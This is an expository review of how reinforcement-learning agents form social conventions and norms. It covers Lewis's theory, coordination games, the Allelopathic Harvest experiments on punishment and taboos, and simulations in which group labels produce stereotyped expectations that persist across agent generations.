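# Social conventions and group stereotypes among reinforcement-learning agents, and how they outlast the agents who formed them

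## Conventions, group labels and learning agents

A social convention is a regular way of behaving, such as driving on the right, that each member of a group follows because the others do, although another behaviour could have worked instead. Researchers also study conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several simulated programs, called agents, learn by trial and error at the same time, so that each agent's behaviour is part of what the others learn from. In some of these simulations the agents carry group labels, which are visible features that several agents share, such as a colour or part of an identity code. The label has no effect of its own, but agents come to treat one another according to it, and agents that join after this habit has formed pick it up too.

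Researchers study how conventions form among agents without any agreement, how they persist after the agents who formed them are gone, and whom they disadvantage. Most of the vocabulary is older than the simulations and comes from philosophy, economics and social psychology.

### What makes a regularity a convention

The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, in which several people must each choose an action, their interests mostly coincide, and their choices can fit together in at least two ways. For example, two people who want to meet must pick the same place, while campers looking for firewood must pick different directions so that no one arrives to find the wood already taken. On Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how a population handles a recurring coordination problem is a convention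 if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do.

The last condition rests on an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), a combination of actions in which nobody could have done better by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. Lewis required slightly more of a convention: nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves or somebody else, had acted differently. For example, a driver who keeps to the right also wants the oncoming driver to keep to the right.

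A convention does not require an agreement. Lewis imagines four campers who once agreed that each would search for wood in a different direction, but who have forgotten the agreement years later. Thomas then replaces Morgan, who always went north. Thomas has never heard of the agreement and has promised nothing, but he still goes north because nobody else searches there.

Lewis's fuller definition adds that all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts criticisms of nearly every clause of the definition, including this one. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to a related requirement, that people who follow a convention must know there is an alternative. His counterexample is an isolated society whose members speak their language by convention even though they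 believe it is the only possible one. For simulations, a looser definition without these knowledge requirements is the only workable one, since a simple learning program has no representation of what other programs know. The looser definition keeps three of Lewis's conditions: agents conform, each benefits from conforming only because others conform, and an alternative exists.

Norms, in the sense used here, are different from conventions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines social norms as patterns of group behaviour that rest on sanctioning, that is, on members approving and disapproving of one another. Drivers who honk at a bad manoeuvre are enforcing a norm. A convention can survive when the punishment stops. The highway patrol fines people for driving on the left, but Lewis points out that a driver who expected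 everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, regardless of the patrol. Expecting others to comply doesn't support a rule against free-riding in the same way, because each person gains by breaking it while the others keep it.

Conventions and norms are not sharply distinct. Some theorists hold that a norm needs only the belief that others expect one to conform, with or without a penalty, a view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Lewis thought that conventions tend to turn into norms, because people reproach those who break them. Authors also use the words loosely. *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gelpí and Cunningham, 2023) uses "norms" for what are conventions, since the agents in its simulation have no action for punishing anyone, and one that departs from the usual pattern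 only fails to make a sale.

### Bach or Stravinsky

People can all benefit from reaching an agreement but differ on which agreement they prefer. The standard example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky (Battle of the Sexes in older texts). Anna and Ben want to spend the evening together at a concert. Anna prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather hear their less preferred composer together than their favorite alone. They choose without consulting each other, and the numbers show how much each outcome is worth to them.

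| | Ben goes to Bach | Ben goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to Bach | Anna 2, Ben 1 | Anna 0, Ben 0 |
| Anna goes to Stravinsky | Anna 0, Ben 0 | Anna 1, Ben 2 |

Attending either concert together is an equilibrium. If Anna and Ben are at the Bach concert, Ben's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if he left to hear Stravinsky alone.

If Anna and Ben never settle on either composer, the game has a third equilibrium, in which each chooses at random. Anna picks Bach with probability 2/3 and Ben picks it with probability 1/3. Neither can gain by changing their own odds. Anna, for example, expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from Bach and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from Stravinsky. But they meet only four times in nine, and each averages 2/3. Under either fixed agreement, even the one who gives in receives 1, so Ben would do better to agree to Bach permanently than to go on without an agreement, although Anna would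 then get twice as much as he does.

The two players can reach a fair solution by watching the same coin and going to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, so that each averages 3/2. Taking turns gives the same result. Both methods require a shared signal or memory. A group label is also a shared signal, but it does not change from one evening to the next. A rule such as "whoever wears purple gets their choice" would bring every mixed pair to the same concert, but it would favour the same people every time.

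In cases of conflictual coordination like this, everyone gains from agreeing on one convention, but agents prefer different ones. These cases do not fit neatly within Lewis's fuller definition, which requires everyone to have approximately the same preferences over the possible outcomes. But Lewis's examples include two people who favour different meeting places, and he accepted some conflict as long as the shared interest in meeting outweighed it.

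With the same payoffs, Ben's expectation about Anna can override his own preference. He should go to the Stravinsky concert, which he prefers, unless he thinks the probability that Anna will be at the Bach concert is above 2/3. If he then goes to Bach, anyone who saw only his choice would wrongly conclude that he preferred Bach.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning agent does not need to reason about anyone in this way. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) describe the basic loop in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is the information it has about its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its learned rule giving the probability of each action for each observation. An agent "prefers" one outcome to another only in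 the sense that the outcome brings it more reward.

The agent has to try actions and adjust its policy towards those that brought reward, because it is never shown which action would have been correct. It also has to keep trying some actions that look worse, or it could never find out that one of them is better.

Rewards are often delayed, so the agent learns to maximise a sum over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the next one, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues set γ to 0.9 in their simulation, where agents gather wood or stone and try to sell it, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. An agent with a discount factor near 0 would gather little that it could not sell at once.

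If there are only a few possible observations, a policy can be a table with one row for each. For larger problems, researchers use a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns an observation into action probabilities. Training adjusts those numbers after each batch of experience. Unlike a table, which stores each case separately, a network generalises, so an adjustment that fits one agent's identity code also shifts the output for similar codes. Sharing a group label makes codes more similar.

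A plain network responds only to the current observation, while a memory network also carries an internal state from one step to the next. A common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to keep in that state and what to discard. Memory helps when the current observation is incomplete. For example, the observation usually doesn't show whether a stranger cheated an hour ago, so an agent without memory can judge the stranger only by appearance.

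When several agents learn at once, the value of each agent's actions changes as the others learn, a problem that a lone learner mostly escapes. Suppose Anna and Ben are both learning agents. While Anna goes to Bach half the time, Bach is worth 0.5 to Ben and Stravinsky is worth 1, so Ben learns to go to Stravinsky. Meanwhile, Anna drifts towards Bach until she goes nine times in ten, which makes Bach worth 0.9 to Ben and Stravinsky 0.2. What Ben learned is now wrong, though the rules of the game haven't changed, and as Ben corrects it, the values that Anna is learning change too.

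Independent learning is still the simplest approach. Each agent learns its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats all the other agents as part of the environment. The alternative is a central program that chooses every agent's action. The number of joint actions then grows quickly (three agents with six actions each have 216), and there would be no convention to study, because no agent would have to anticipate what another will do.

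Independent learners can keep adapting to one another without settling. But Wunder, Littman and Babes, as summarised by Albrecht and colleagues, studied an idealised form of independent learning with vanishingly small learning steps and predicted that it reaches an equilibrium in games like Bach or Stravinsky. The prediction does not specify which equilibrium, and therefore which player it favours.

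### Expectations about groups

Two people who meet every week can learn each other's habits, but learning the habits of strangers is slow and takes effort. Tang and colleagues think this explains much of the appeal of conventions, which narrow down what a stranger is likely to do. Group labels offer a way to learn about strangers with even less effort.

A stereotyped expectation is a prediction about an individual based on their group label rather than their own record. For example, a waiter who has never seen a couple before might hand the wine list to the man because he is a man. Individuation means predicting what someone will do only from what is known about that person. A waiter who has served the couple for years and hands the list to the woman because she always orders the wine is individuating.

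Economists also distinguish two reasons for treating people by their group. Statistical discrimination means using a visible feature because it correlates with something that matters and is hard to see. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1972 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps. For example, a landlord who cannot check whether applicants pay on time might turn students away because earlier students paid late. Taste-based discrimination comes from a preference for or against the group itself. A landlord who dislikes students would turn away even one who had always paid on time.

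Better information distinguishes the two landlords, because it gives only the first a reason to stop looking at the label. In real life, motives are mixed and hard to observe. Learning agents are useful partly because the experimenter writes the reward function and can leave taste out of it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did so in a simulated boat race whose agents choose rowing partners. No reward depends on a partner's colour as such, so any bias towards a colour has to come from experience. Agents with memory networks were less biased than agents without them, but after training in biased populations, both kinds still discriminated substantially.

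Statistical discrimination starts from an existing correlation between label and behaviour. Behavioural confirmation, in which expecting someone to act a certain way leads them to do so, can create that correlation. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) give a household example in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*. Someone who believes their partner would rather clean than cook will tend to offer to cook. The partner then cleans and becomes more likely to offer to clean next time, even if they had no strong preference at the start.

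Gelpí and colleagues also cite an experiment by the psychologists Skrypnek and Snyder, who had male and female students divide stereotypically masculine and feminine tasks without seeing each other. The men gave more of the masculine tasks to partners they believed were male. On the next task, women whose partners had believed they were men chose more masculine work for themselves.

Other accounts attribute stereotyping to people's motives, such as promoting their own group or justifying existing inequalities, or to the limits of human attention and memory. Gelpí and colleagues argue that coordination can produce stereotypes even among unbiased individuals with enough mental capacity to know everyone personally. Researchers can test this with simulated agents, whose motives and capacity they control.

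### Generations without descent

Thomas the camper picked up a habit from people without knowing they had agreed on it. Researchers simulate this situation by replacing some trained agents with untrained ones. A generation has passed when none of the earlier agents is left.

These agents have no offspring, and a newcomer inherits none of its predecessor's policy. It starts untrained and learns from its own rewards, as the first agents did, but they learned among other untrained agents, whereas the newcomer learns among agents whose behaviour is already settled. Gelpí and colleagues hypothesised that early expectations would keep shaping the environment in this way after the agents who held them were gone. If newcomers do end up acting like the agents who have left, the cause must be something that was still there when they arrived. It therefore matters a good deal whether the experimenter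 replaces every agent or keeps at least one trained agent in place throughout.

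## How independent learners settle on one convention

Before newcomers can learn a convention, earlier agents have to settle on one without being able to predict what the others will do. Computer scientists modelled this process long before they used agents with neural networks.

### Early models

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked how machines could agree on a convention that their designer could not choose for them. In their example, the robots in a factory must all settle on the same one of two attachments, both invented years after the robots went into service. The designer could not have programmed that choice, but could have given the robots a general rule for learning from their own results.

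In the model, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step, and each picks one of two actions, such as driving on the left or on the right. Both earn +1 if they pick the same action and −1 if they don't. The agents cannot tell one another apart, and each remembers only what it did and what it earned. Under a rule called highest cumulative reward, an agent switches actions only when the other one has earned it more in total.

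A group of four is enough to show how chance decides the outcome. Suppose Anna and Ben start by driving on the left, Carla and Dan start by driving on the right, and all four have totals of zero.

| Meeting | Payoff to each | Totals afterwards | Who changes side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | +1 | Anna: left +1. Ben: left +1 | Nobody |
| Anna and Carla | −1 | Anna: left 0. Carla: right −1 | Carla, to the left |
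| Ben and Dan | −1 | Ben: left 0. Dan: right −1 | Dan, to the left |

Carla changes because her total for the right is now −1, while her total for the left, which she has never tried, is still 0. Anna loses a point too, but the point she earned with Ben keeps her total for the left at 0. This only ties with her total for the right, so she doesn't change. All four now drive on the left, and every further meeting adds to their totals for the left. If Carla and Dan had met first instead, they would have had the extra point, and everyone would have ended up on the right.

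In a larger group, if a share p of the agents drive on the left, driving on the left earns an average of 2p − 1 points per meeting and driving on the right earns 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5 the two earn the same. Driving on the left earns 0.2 points more per meeting at p = 0.55 and 1.2 points more at p = 0.8, so each agent that switches to the majority side gives the rest more reason to switch too.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that agents using this rule almost certainly reach a convention if they meet enough times, and that they never leave it. The number of meetings needed grows at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of agents, because random pairing takes a long time to reach the last few. In simulations with 100 agents, 3,010 of 4,000 runs had more than 85% of the agents on one side after 800 meetings, or about 16 per agent. When agents wiped their memory each time they changed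 side, 3,298 runs reached that level. Old results can mislead a learner because they reflect how the other agents used to behave.

The same rule was of little practical use in a prisoner's dilemma because the agents, though certain to cooperate eventually, took far too long to do so. In this game, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does.

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau (2007) studied agents that learned from repeated play with changing partners. A follow-up by Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, placed 225 such agents on a grid and had them choose a side of the road. Over repeated runs, the agents settled on left and right about equally often. Agents using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, agreed within about 100 rounds. Agents that counted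 their partners' past actions and chose the best response needed about 50,000 rounds.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents agreed on a convention sooner when they met only their nearest neighbours, probably because the same neighbours met so often. The researchers had thought these agents might form pockets with different conventions, which would slow agreement. But Sugawara found, in *Emergence of Conventions in Conflict Situations in Complex Agent Network Environments*, that agents on some networks learned locally consistent actions without ever learning a convention for the whole network.

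In these road games, the agents don't care which side becomes the convention. Sugawara (2011), in *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, gave agents a conflict that recurred until they resolved it. Selfish agents with a clear order of preferences formed stable and efficient conventions, while indecisive agents that tolerated bad results made their societies unstable.

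### Allelopathic Harvest

In these models, a driver chooses a side of the road in a single move. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied conflictual coordination in a larger world, where agents must discover what they could agree on and learn the sequences of movements that would bring it about. The agents are model-free, meaning that they adjust their policies only according to the rewards they have received, without using knowledge of how their world works to plan ahead.

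The researchers think some human conventions form this way, as habits. In an example they borrow from David Hume, two people rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. If the wind changes, the rowers have to find a new stroke by trial and error.

The simulated world is called Allelopathic Harvest, after the effect plants have on one another's growth. In it, 24 agents move around a grid with 685 berry plants in five colours. Each episode, or round of play, begins with 137 plants of each colour and no ripe berries. An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it, earning 2 points if the berry is its preferred colour and 1 point otherwise. The plant then has to ripen again. Agents can also fire a planting beam at an unripe berry to change its colour. This turns the agent the same colour, so others nearby can see what it last planted.

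Each berry's chance of ripening rises with the number of plants on the whole map that share its colour, and rises more steeply as that number grows. Berries therefore ripen slowly when the five colours are equally common and fastest when the whole map is one colour, whichever colour that is. An episode lasts 8,000 steps, long enough for agents to benefit from planting early. With two colours and two groups, the choice has the same structure as the game Bach or Stravinsky, except that the agents must also learn how to carry it out.

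Köster and colleagues show that complete agreement on any colour is an equilibrium as long as no agent's taste is too strong. Let F(x) be the ripening chance of a colour that covers a share x of the plants. Suppose a single dissenter could turn at most a share δ of the plants to its preferred colour, whose berries it values t times as much as the others. Planting them does not pay if

t < (F(1) − F(1 − δ)) / F(δ).

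The numerator is the drop in the common colour's chance of ripening, and the denominator is the dissenter's colour's chance of ripening. If, for example, F(x) = x³ and δ = 0.1, the fraction is (1 − 0.729) / 0.001 = 271, so the dissenter would have to value its preferred berries more than 271 times as much as the others. In most of the experiments, t was only 2.

### Measuring a convention

Köster and colleagues measure how far a group has formed a convention by comparing the mix of berry colours on the map with the mix they would expect if every agent planted only its preferred colour and all were equally good at planting. When 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents prefer four different colours, the expected shares are 46%, 21%, 17% and 17%, and zero for a fifth colour that nobody prefers. The further the actual mix is from the expected one, the higher the degree of convention.

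The score can rise even if nobody has started to plant against their own taste, because the largest group's colour would also spread if the smaller groups stopped planting and ate instead. The researchers also recorded what each group planted, which is needed to tell the two cases apart. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related criticism of work on language-model societies, arguing that convergence alone does not show that a norm has emerged, because different social processes can lead to similar behaviour.

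### Why agreement stalls

Köster and colleagues separated the obstacles to agreement by varying the plants' colours at the start of each episode and the agents' tastes.

| Plants at the start | Agents' tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | The highest rewards possible |
| All yellow | Four groups of six, each preferring a different colour | As many berries eaten as possible, but unequal rewards |
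| Five colours equally | All prefer yellow | Lower rewards |
| Five colours equally | Four groups of six, each preferring a different colour | The lowest rewards |

When every plant was already yellow, agents that preferred other colours soon learned not to plant or zap at all. The same thing happened in a test in which all 24 agents preferred red. They never seriously tried to turn the map red, although each of them would have earned twice as much per berry on a red map as on a yellow one. To change the map from yellow to red, they would have had to go through a mixed stage in which everything ripens slowly.

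When the agents had to reach agreement themselves, they did less well, even if they all wanted the same colour. This is the free-rider problem, because every agent gains from faster ripening whether or not it helped. An agent that plants gives up time it could have spent eating, and 23 others share the benefit. The agents stopped spreading the leading colour once it covered about 58% of the plants, or some 400 of 685. If ripening followed the x³ curve used above, berries at that point would ripen at a fifth of the fastest possible rate.

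Differing tastes also make it hard to start a convention. Early on, when no colour is ahead, an agent's planting is likely to be wasted because others will replant the same spots in their own colours. The four equal groups worked against one another, zapped more than agents with a single taste and ate fewer berries. The researchers then varied the size of the largest group. While that group was small, agents planted very little of whichever colour was most common. Above a threshold size, their planting of that colour jumped to the level that takes a colour to 0.58. A large group seemed necessary for this but did not guarantee it.

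The researchers count eleven stable states: the even mix, five partial agreements near 0.58, and five complete agreements, which agents could not reach from most starting conditions. They call all eleven conventions, but that label for the even mix is hard to reconcile with their own measure, which gives a score close to zero to a map that only reflects everybody's tastes.

### Which colour wins

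In longer training runs, the researchers used groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, and the group of 11 preferred red. At first each group planted its own colour, and green and yellow survived for a while as secondary colours. Then the agents that preferred blue began to plant red. Those that preferred yellow later did the same, and yellow then collapsed. Red came to dominate although fewer than half the agents preferred it. Total planting also fell steadily, which suggests that agents were undoing less of one another's work. Runs with other random starting points gave similar results.

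This is strong evidence of a convention, because some agents were working for a colour that carried a lower reward for them. Ben does the same when he goes to hear Bach because Anna will be there.

A smaller group could still prevail if its reward was high enough. In a test with 16 agents on one side and 8 on the other, Köster and colleagues raised the reward that the 8 got for their preferred berry. At very high values, the smaller group moved the map towards its own colour. In six further runs, groups whose members all earned 3 points for their preferred berry generally did better than groups whose members earned between 2 and 5, with the same average. The researchers had expected the mixed groups to do better because the members with the highest rewards could take the lead.

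Even a berry's brightness could decide which convention formed. When there were four equal groups and the researchers made one berry colour brighter than the rest, the agents settled on that colour. The economist Thomas Schelling found something similar when he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without arranging a place, and most chose Grand Central Station. They thought about which place would stand out to the other person. The agents converged without such reasoning because their networks add up the visual input, so a brighter berry has a larger effect on them, and all 24 networks share this bias.

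The agents' conventions also changed slowly, over many episodes. In one version, the researchers trained 12 networks, of which 5 preferred red, 3 blue, 2 green and 2 yellow. They drew 24 players from these networks at random for each episode, so the same network could control several players and the balance of tastes varied between episodes. Agents could have earned more reward by noticing which taste was most common in the current episode and settling on that colour, but they never learned to do so. Because the plants return to an even mix at the start of every episode, a convention could persist only in the agents' policies.

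### Punishment with and without a rule

Theorists disagree about whether the power to punish helps people act together, but in Allelopathic Harvest it hindered coordination. Each agent could "zap" another with a beam that removed it from the game for 200 steps. When Köster and colleagues disabled this beam, the agents agreed more thoroughly on a colour, on average over several independent runs.

The beam was at least as useful for competing as for punishing. An agent that zaps a neighbour has the nearby berries to itself for a while, whatever the neighbour has been planting. When the researchers added walls that confined agents to one quarter of the map and made escape harder, the agents zapped one another more. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a related game called Harvest, in which apples stop growing back once agents have picked an area bare. Agents learn to use a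 time-out beam to keep competitors out of play. The apples then last because fewer agents are picking them, even though no agent holds back.

Punishment can support a rule only if agents direct it at rule-breakers, which learning agents have to discover how to do. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied this step using a different berry-picking task. Eight agents collect berries, which are plentiful and worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, that agent gets only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it very hard to learn which berry caused the loss.

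In some runs the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one was marked with a colour that the other agents could see but it could not. A zapped agent lost 35 points, and the agent that zapped it lost 20 if the target was unmarked but gained 15 if it was marked. Agents never learned to avoid the poison without the taboo. When the berry was taboo, they learned in a fixed order. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then became good at catching marked ones, and only then began to avoid the berry.

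The researchers then added a second taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a silly rule. Agents now learned to avoid the poison faster and spent less time poisoned. The second taboo helped because it gave everyone more practice at enforcement, since chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same skill whichever taboo it broke. Agents must still learn to avoid each kind of berry separately, but once enforcement is quick and reliable, they learn much more easily that eating a taboo berry leads to losing points.

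Differences between the groups support this account. Across 15 independently trained groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to have less poisoning later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker, at −0.50, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tested trained agents individually in a room with only a berry or a marked agent, and the results matched.

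Enforcing a pointless rule has a drawback, however, and the silly rule raised the groups' total reward only in the middle stages of training. The researchers also chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The experiment therefore explains how agents learn to enforce an existing rule, but not how a group without rules develops one.

### Learning what the group punishes

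Vinitsky and colleagues removed the fixed taboos. Their agents can see every act of punishment in the group and what the target looked like just beforehand. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a network that estimates how likely the group is to punish an agent in a given situation. An agent receives a small bonus for zapping another agent when the estimated probability is at least one half, and a penalty twice as large when it is lower. All agents therefore have a motive to punish as the group does, but which behaviour they punish depends on the group's history.

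The experiment used a version of Allelopathic Harvest with 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents preferred red, half preferred green, and none preferred blue. Agents usually turned grey after eating, which made free-riders easy to spot. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier brought the leading colour to more than half of the plants on average and earned more reward than groups without it, even after losses from being punished. The total amount of zapping hardly changed, but its targets did, since planting the leading colour became safer than free-riding or planting another colour.

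Together with the earlier result, this suggests that whether the power to punish helps or harms coordination depends on the agents' incentives. The beam hindered coordination when agents used it only for their own gain, but helped when they also had a reason to follow the group. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of colours and what the beam does.

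The classifier also produced what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Untrained agents act more or less at random, and they all learn to punish whatever they happened to punish most often at the start. If the group happens to plant a lot of blue early on and punishes agents that do not plant, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. Some groups settled on blue this way, although no agent in them would have been worse off with red or green, and each of those colors would have made half of them better off.

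A second game tested which parts of the design mattered. In it, agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from punishments they witnessed themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those that saw every punishment. The agents also had to stop updating their classifiers after a while; otherwise, the group's rewards rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier gets no more examples of punishment for breaking it and may stop classifying that behaviour as wrong.

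### Agreement by other means

Punishment lowers rewards, and agents can do without it, as the traders simulated by Tang and colleagues do. When agents enforce a norm, milder methods may work better. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which reviews recent work, cites a finding by Tzeng and colleagues that telling or hinting enforces norms faster than sanctions alone. It also describes agents by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan that work out a group's unstated rules by forming explicit hypotheses and revising them as they watch others, which the habit-driven berry pickers could not do.

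Designers can also steer the outcome. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), agents still act on what they see locally, but they all learn from rewards predicted by one shared model. The designers train this model on preferences about how the group should behave. The agents never see the overall goal, and nobody punishes them for missing it. This method leaves less to chance than the bandwagon effect, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a good outcome.

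Independent learners can also use a shared signal to settle on one convention. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a simplified version of a mathematical theory by Morsky and Akçay, in which a norm specifies how an agent should respond to a signal and what it should expect of others. In the main example, two cars approach a crossing, each facing its own light. Suppose each driver earns 3 if both stop. If only one goes, that driver earns 4 and the other earns 1, and if both go, they crash and earn nothing.

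Each driver averages 2.5 when the lights always show one red and one green. Drivers earn 3 each when both stop, so lights that sometimes show red to both can do better. But if both lights are red too often, a driver facing red will be tempted to go, expecting the other to stop. With these payoffs, and lights that never show green to both, obeying the signal is in each driver's interest only if both lights are red at most a third of the time. At exactly a third, a driver facing red has an even chance that the other will stop, so stopping and going are both worth 2. Each driver then averages about 2.67 over all signals.

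## How a group label becomes a convention

A group label can coordinate a buyer and a seller much as a traffic light coordinates two drivers. Gelpí and colleagues used a simulated economy to study how agents come to rely on a label that describes some of them inaccurately.

### The produce-and-trade task

The simulation is adapted from the AI Economist, a simulated economy that other researchers built to test tax policies. Agents collect wood and stone, and each takes one of seven actions per turn.

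| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Chop wood | 1 wood, if successful |
| Mine stone | 1 stone, if successful |
| Build a house from 1 wood and 1 stone | 15 points, if successful |
| Sell wood | 1 point for 2 wood, if the buyer guesses "wood" |
| Sell stone | 1 point for 2 stone, if the buyer guesses "stone" |
| Buy wood | 1 wood for 2 points |
| Buy stone | 1 stone for 2 points |

Every agent has one of three specialties, which fixes its chance of success at each kind of work.

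| | Chopping | Mining | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Miner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Builder | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Only selling depends on what another agent does. The buyer is a single learning agent called the market decider. It sees only the seller's identity code, a string of 16 ones and zeros, and guesses whether the seller has brought wood or stone. If the guess is wrong, the seller keeps its goods but has wasted a turn.

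The market decider earns 1 point for a completed sale and loses 1 point for a wrong guess. If it guesses correctly but the seller has fewer than two units, it loses 0.3 points, so a correct guess is always better than a wrong one. The decider earns as much from wood as from stone, so it has no reason to favour either resource or any group of sellers. Gelpí and colleagues use this one buyer to represent a whole society's beliefs about a group.

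The sellers see even less. Each sees only six numbers, which show how much wood, stone and money it has and whether it has more than a minimum of each. It does not see its own identity code or anything about the other agents, so if sellers with the same label come to behave alike, they cannot be copying one another or trying to fit in with their group. They can learn how the decider treats them only from whether their sales succeed.

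### How the agents learn

The decider and each seller have their own neural networks, which start with random settings. One network, the actor, turns an observation into a probability for each action. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. After each epoch, which is a fixed stretch of play, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts both networks using the agent's own stored experience.

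PPO compares what followed each action with what the critic had estimated. The difference, Â, is the action's advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but PPO discourages large changes. For each stored action, it tries to maximise

min(rÂ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × Â),

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function replaces any r below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearer limit. Suppose an agent sold stone with probability 0.10 and did better than the critic estimated. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the score, but raising it further adds nothing. A small bonus for unpredictable behaviour also keeps the agents trying other actions.

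In Tang and colleagues' earlier version of the task, all agents with the same label and specialty shared one network. Separate networks make the test stricter because each seller has to learn for itself which sales succeed.

### Learning every seller separately

In their first study, Gelpí and colleagues assigned the identity codes at random, so no part of a code indicated its owner's skill. The market decider could do well only by individuation, learning about each seller separately. In a population of 300, its guesses eventually matched the sellers' skills 95% of the time. The sellers mostly collected and sold what they were good at.

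The decider took longer to learn about a larger population but eventually became about as accurate. The researchers measured these effects with partial η², the share of variation that one factor explains once the variation due to the other factors is set aside. It was 0.39 for population size, 0.64 for training time, and 0.19 for the interaction between them, which reflects the slower rise in accuracy in larger populations. With sellers it had never met, the decider was right only half the time, because nothing it had learned about other codes applied to them.

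This baseline study shows that the decider's network is large enough to represent 300 individuals, so network size cannot be the reason if the decider later judges sellers by their group.

### Adding a group label

In the second study, three of the 16 digits indicated a seller's group. Half of each group shared a specialty, and the other two specialties made up a quarter each. In a population of 300, a group of 100 might contain 50 choppers, 25 miners and 25 builders. The choppers in this "wood group" are majority agents, because the label is associated with their skill, and the miners are minority agents. The other 13 digits still identified each seller, so the decider could have learned about everyone individually, as before.

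It quickly learned to expect wood from the wood group and stone from the stone group. The minority agents then began to do work that didn't match their skills. The table shows how the share of collecting and selling that matched an agent's skill differed from the share in the first study. Cohen's d expresses the same difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

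| | Collecting | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Minority agents | −20.9 percentage points (d = −1.42) | −11 percentage points (d = −0.96) |
| Majority agents | +6.5 percentage points (d = 0.44) | +3.7 percentage points (d = 0.32) |

The decider expected wood from the miners in the wood group, they brought it wood more often, and their sales strengthened its expectation, a pattern known as behavioural confirmation. Conformity was far from complete on average, but the minority agents were still moving away from their skills as training went on. The standard errors are 0.2 percentage points or less, partly because the researchers measured the same simulated societies repeatedly, so the size of the differences is more informative than their statistical significance.

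The decider relied on the group label much more in larger populations, according to an analysis by Gelpí and colleagues that also accounted for the stage of training. In a small population, it usually expected minority agents to follow their own skills, only 8 percentage points less often than it expected this of majority agents (d = 0.78). The gap was much wider in larger populations (d of at least 2.14), and with 600 agents nearly all the decider's guesses about minority agents followed the label. The paper gives the size of the small population as 30 agents in the text but 100 in the caption of the matching graph, so it is unclear at what size the decider begins to rely mainly on the label.

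Tang and colleagues show more directly that the decider's guesses cause the change. They ran 900 simulations, and in half of them the decider guessed at random instead of learning. For each minority agent, they subtracted the share of time it spent on the work it was good at from the share it spent on the work it was bad at. The difference averaged −0.51 with a random decider and 0.06 with a learning one. The groups and skills were the same in both conditions, so a mixed group does not produce conformity unless the decider acts on what it has learned.

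Minority agents conformed heavily in some simulations and hardly at all in others, although the average of 0.06 is close to an even division of their time. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and its standard deviation was 0.68. If every value in that range were equally common, the standard deviation would be 0.58, so the results must have clustered towards the two ends. Part of this spread comes from combining different conditions in one average. Tang and colleagues varied the population from 64 to 256 and the majority's share from 50% to 90%, and minority agents conformed more in larger populations and when they made up a smaller share.

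### Why the label comes first

With 300 agents and three labels, 100 agents share each label, so the market decider meets each label about 100 times as often as it meets any one agent. That ratio would be about 10 with 30 agents and 200 with 600.

Every agent in this simulation acts on every turn, so agents meet each seller no less often in a larger population. But PPO averages over all the sales in an epoch. One seller's sales make up about 1/300 of that average in a population of 300, while its group's sales make up about a third in a population of any size. This probably explains why agents take longer to learn about individual sellers in a larger population, but no longer to learn the group label.

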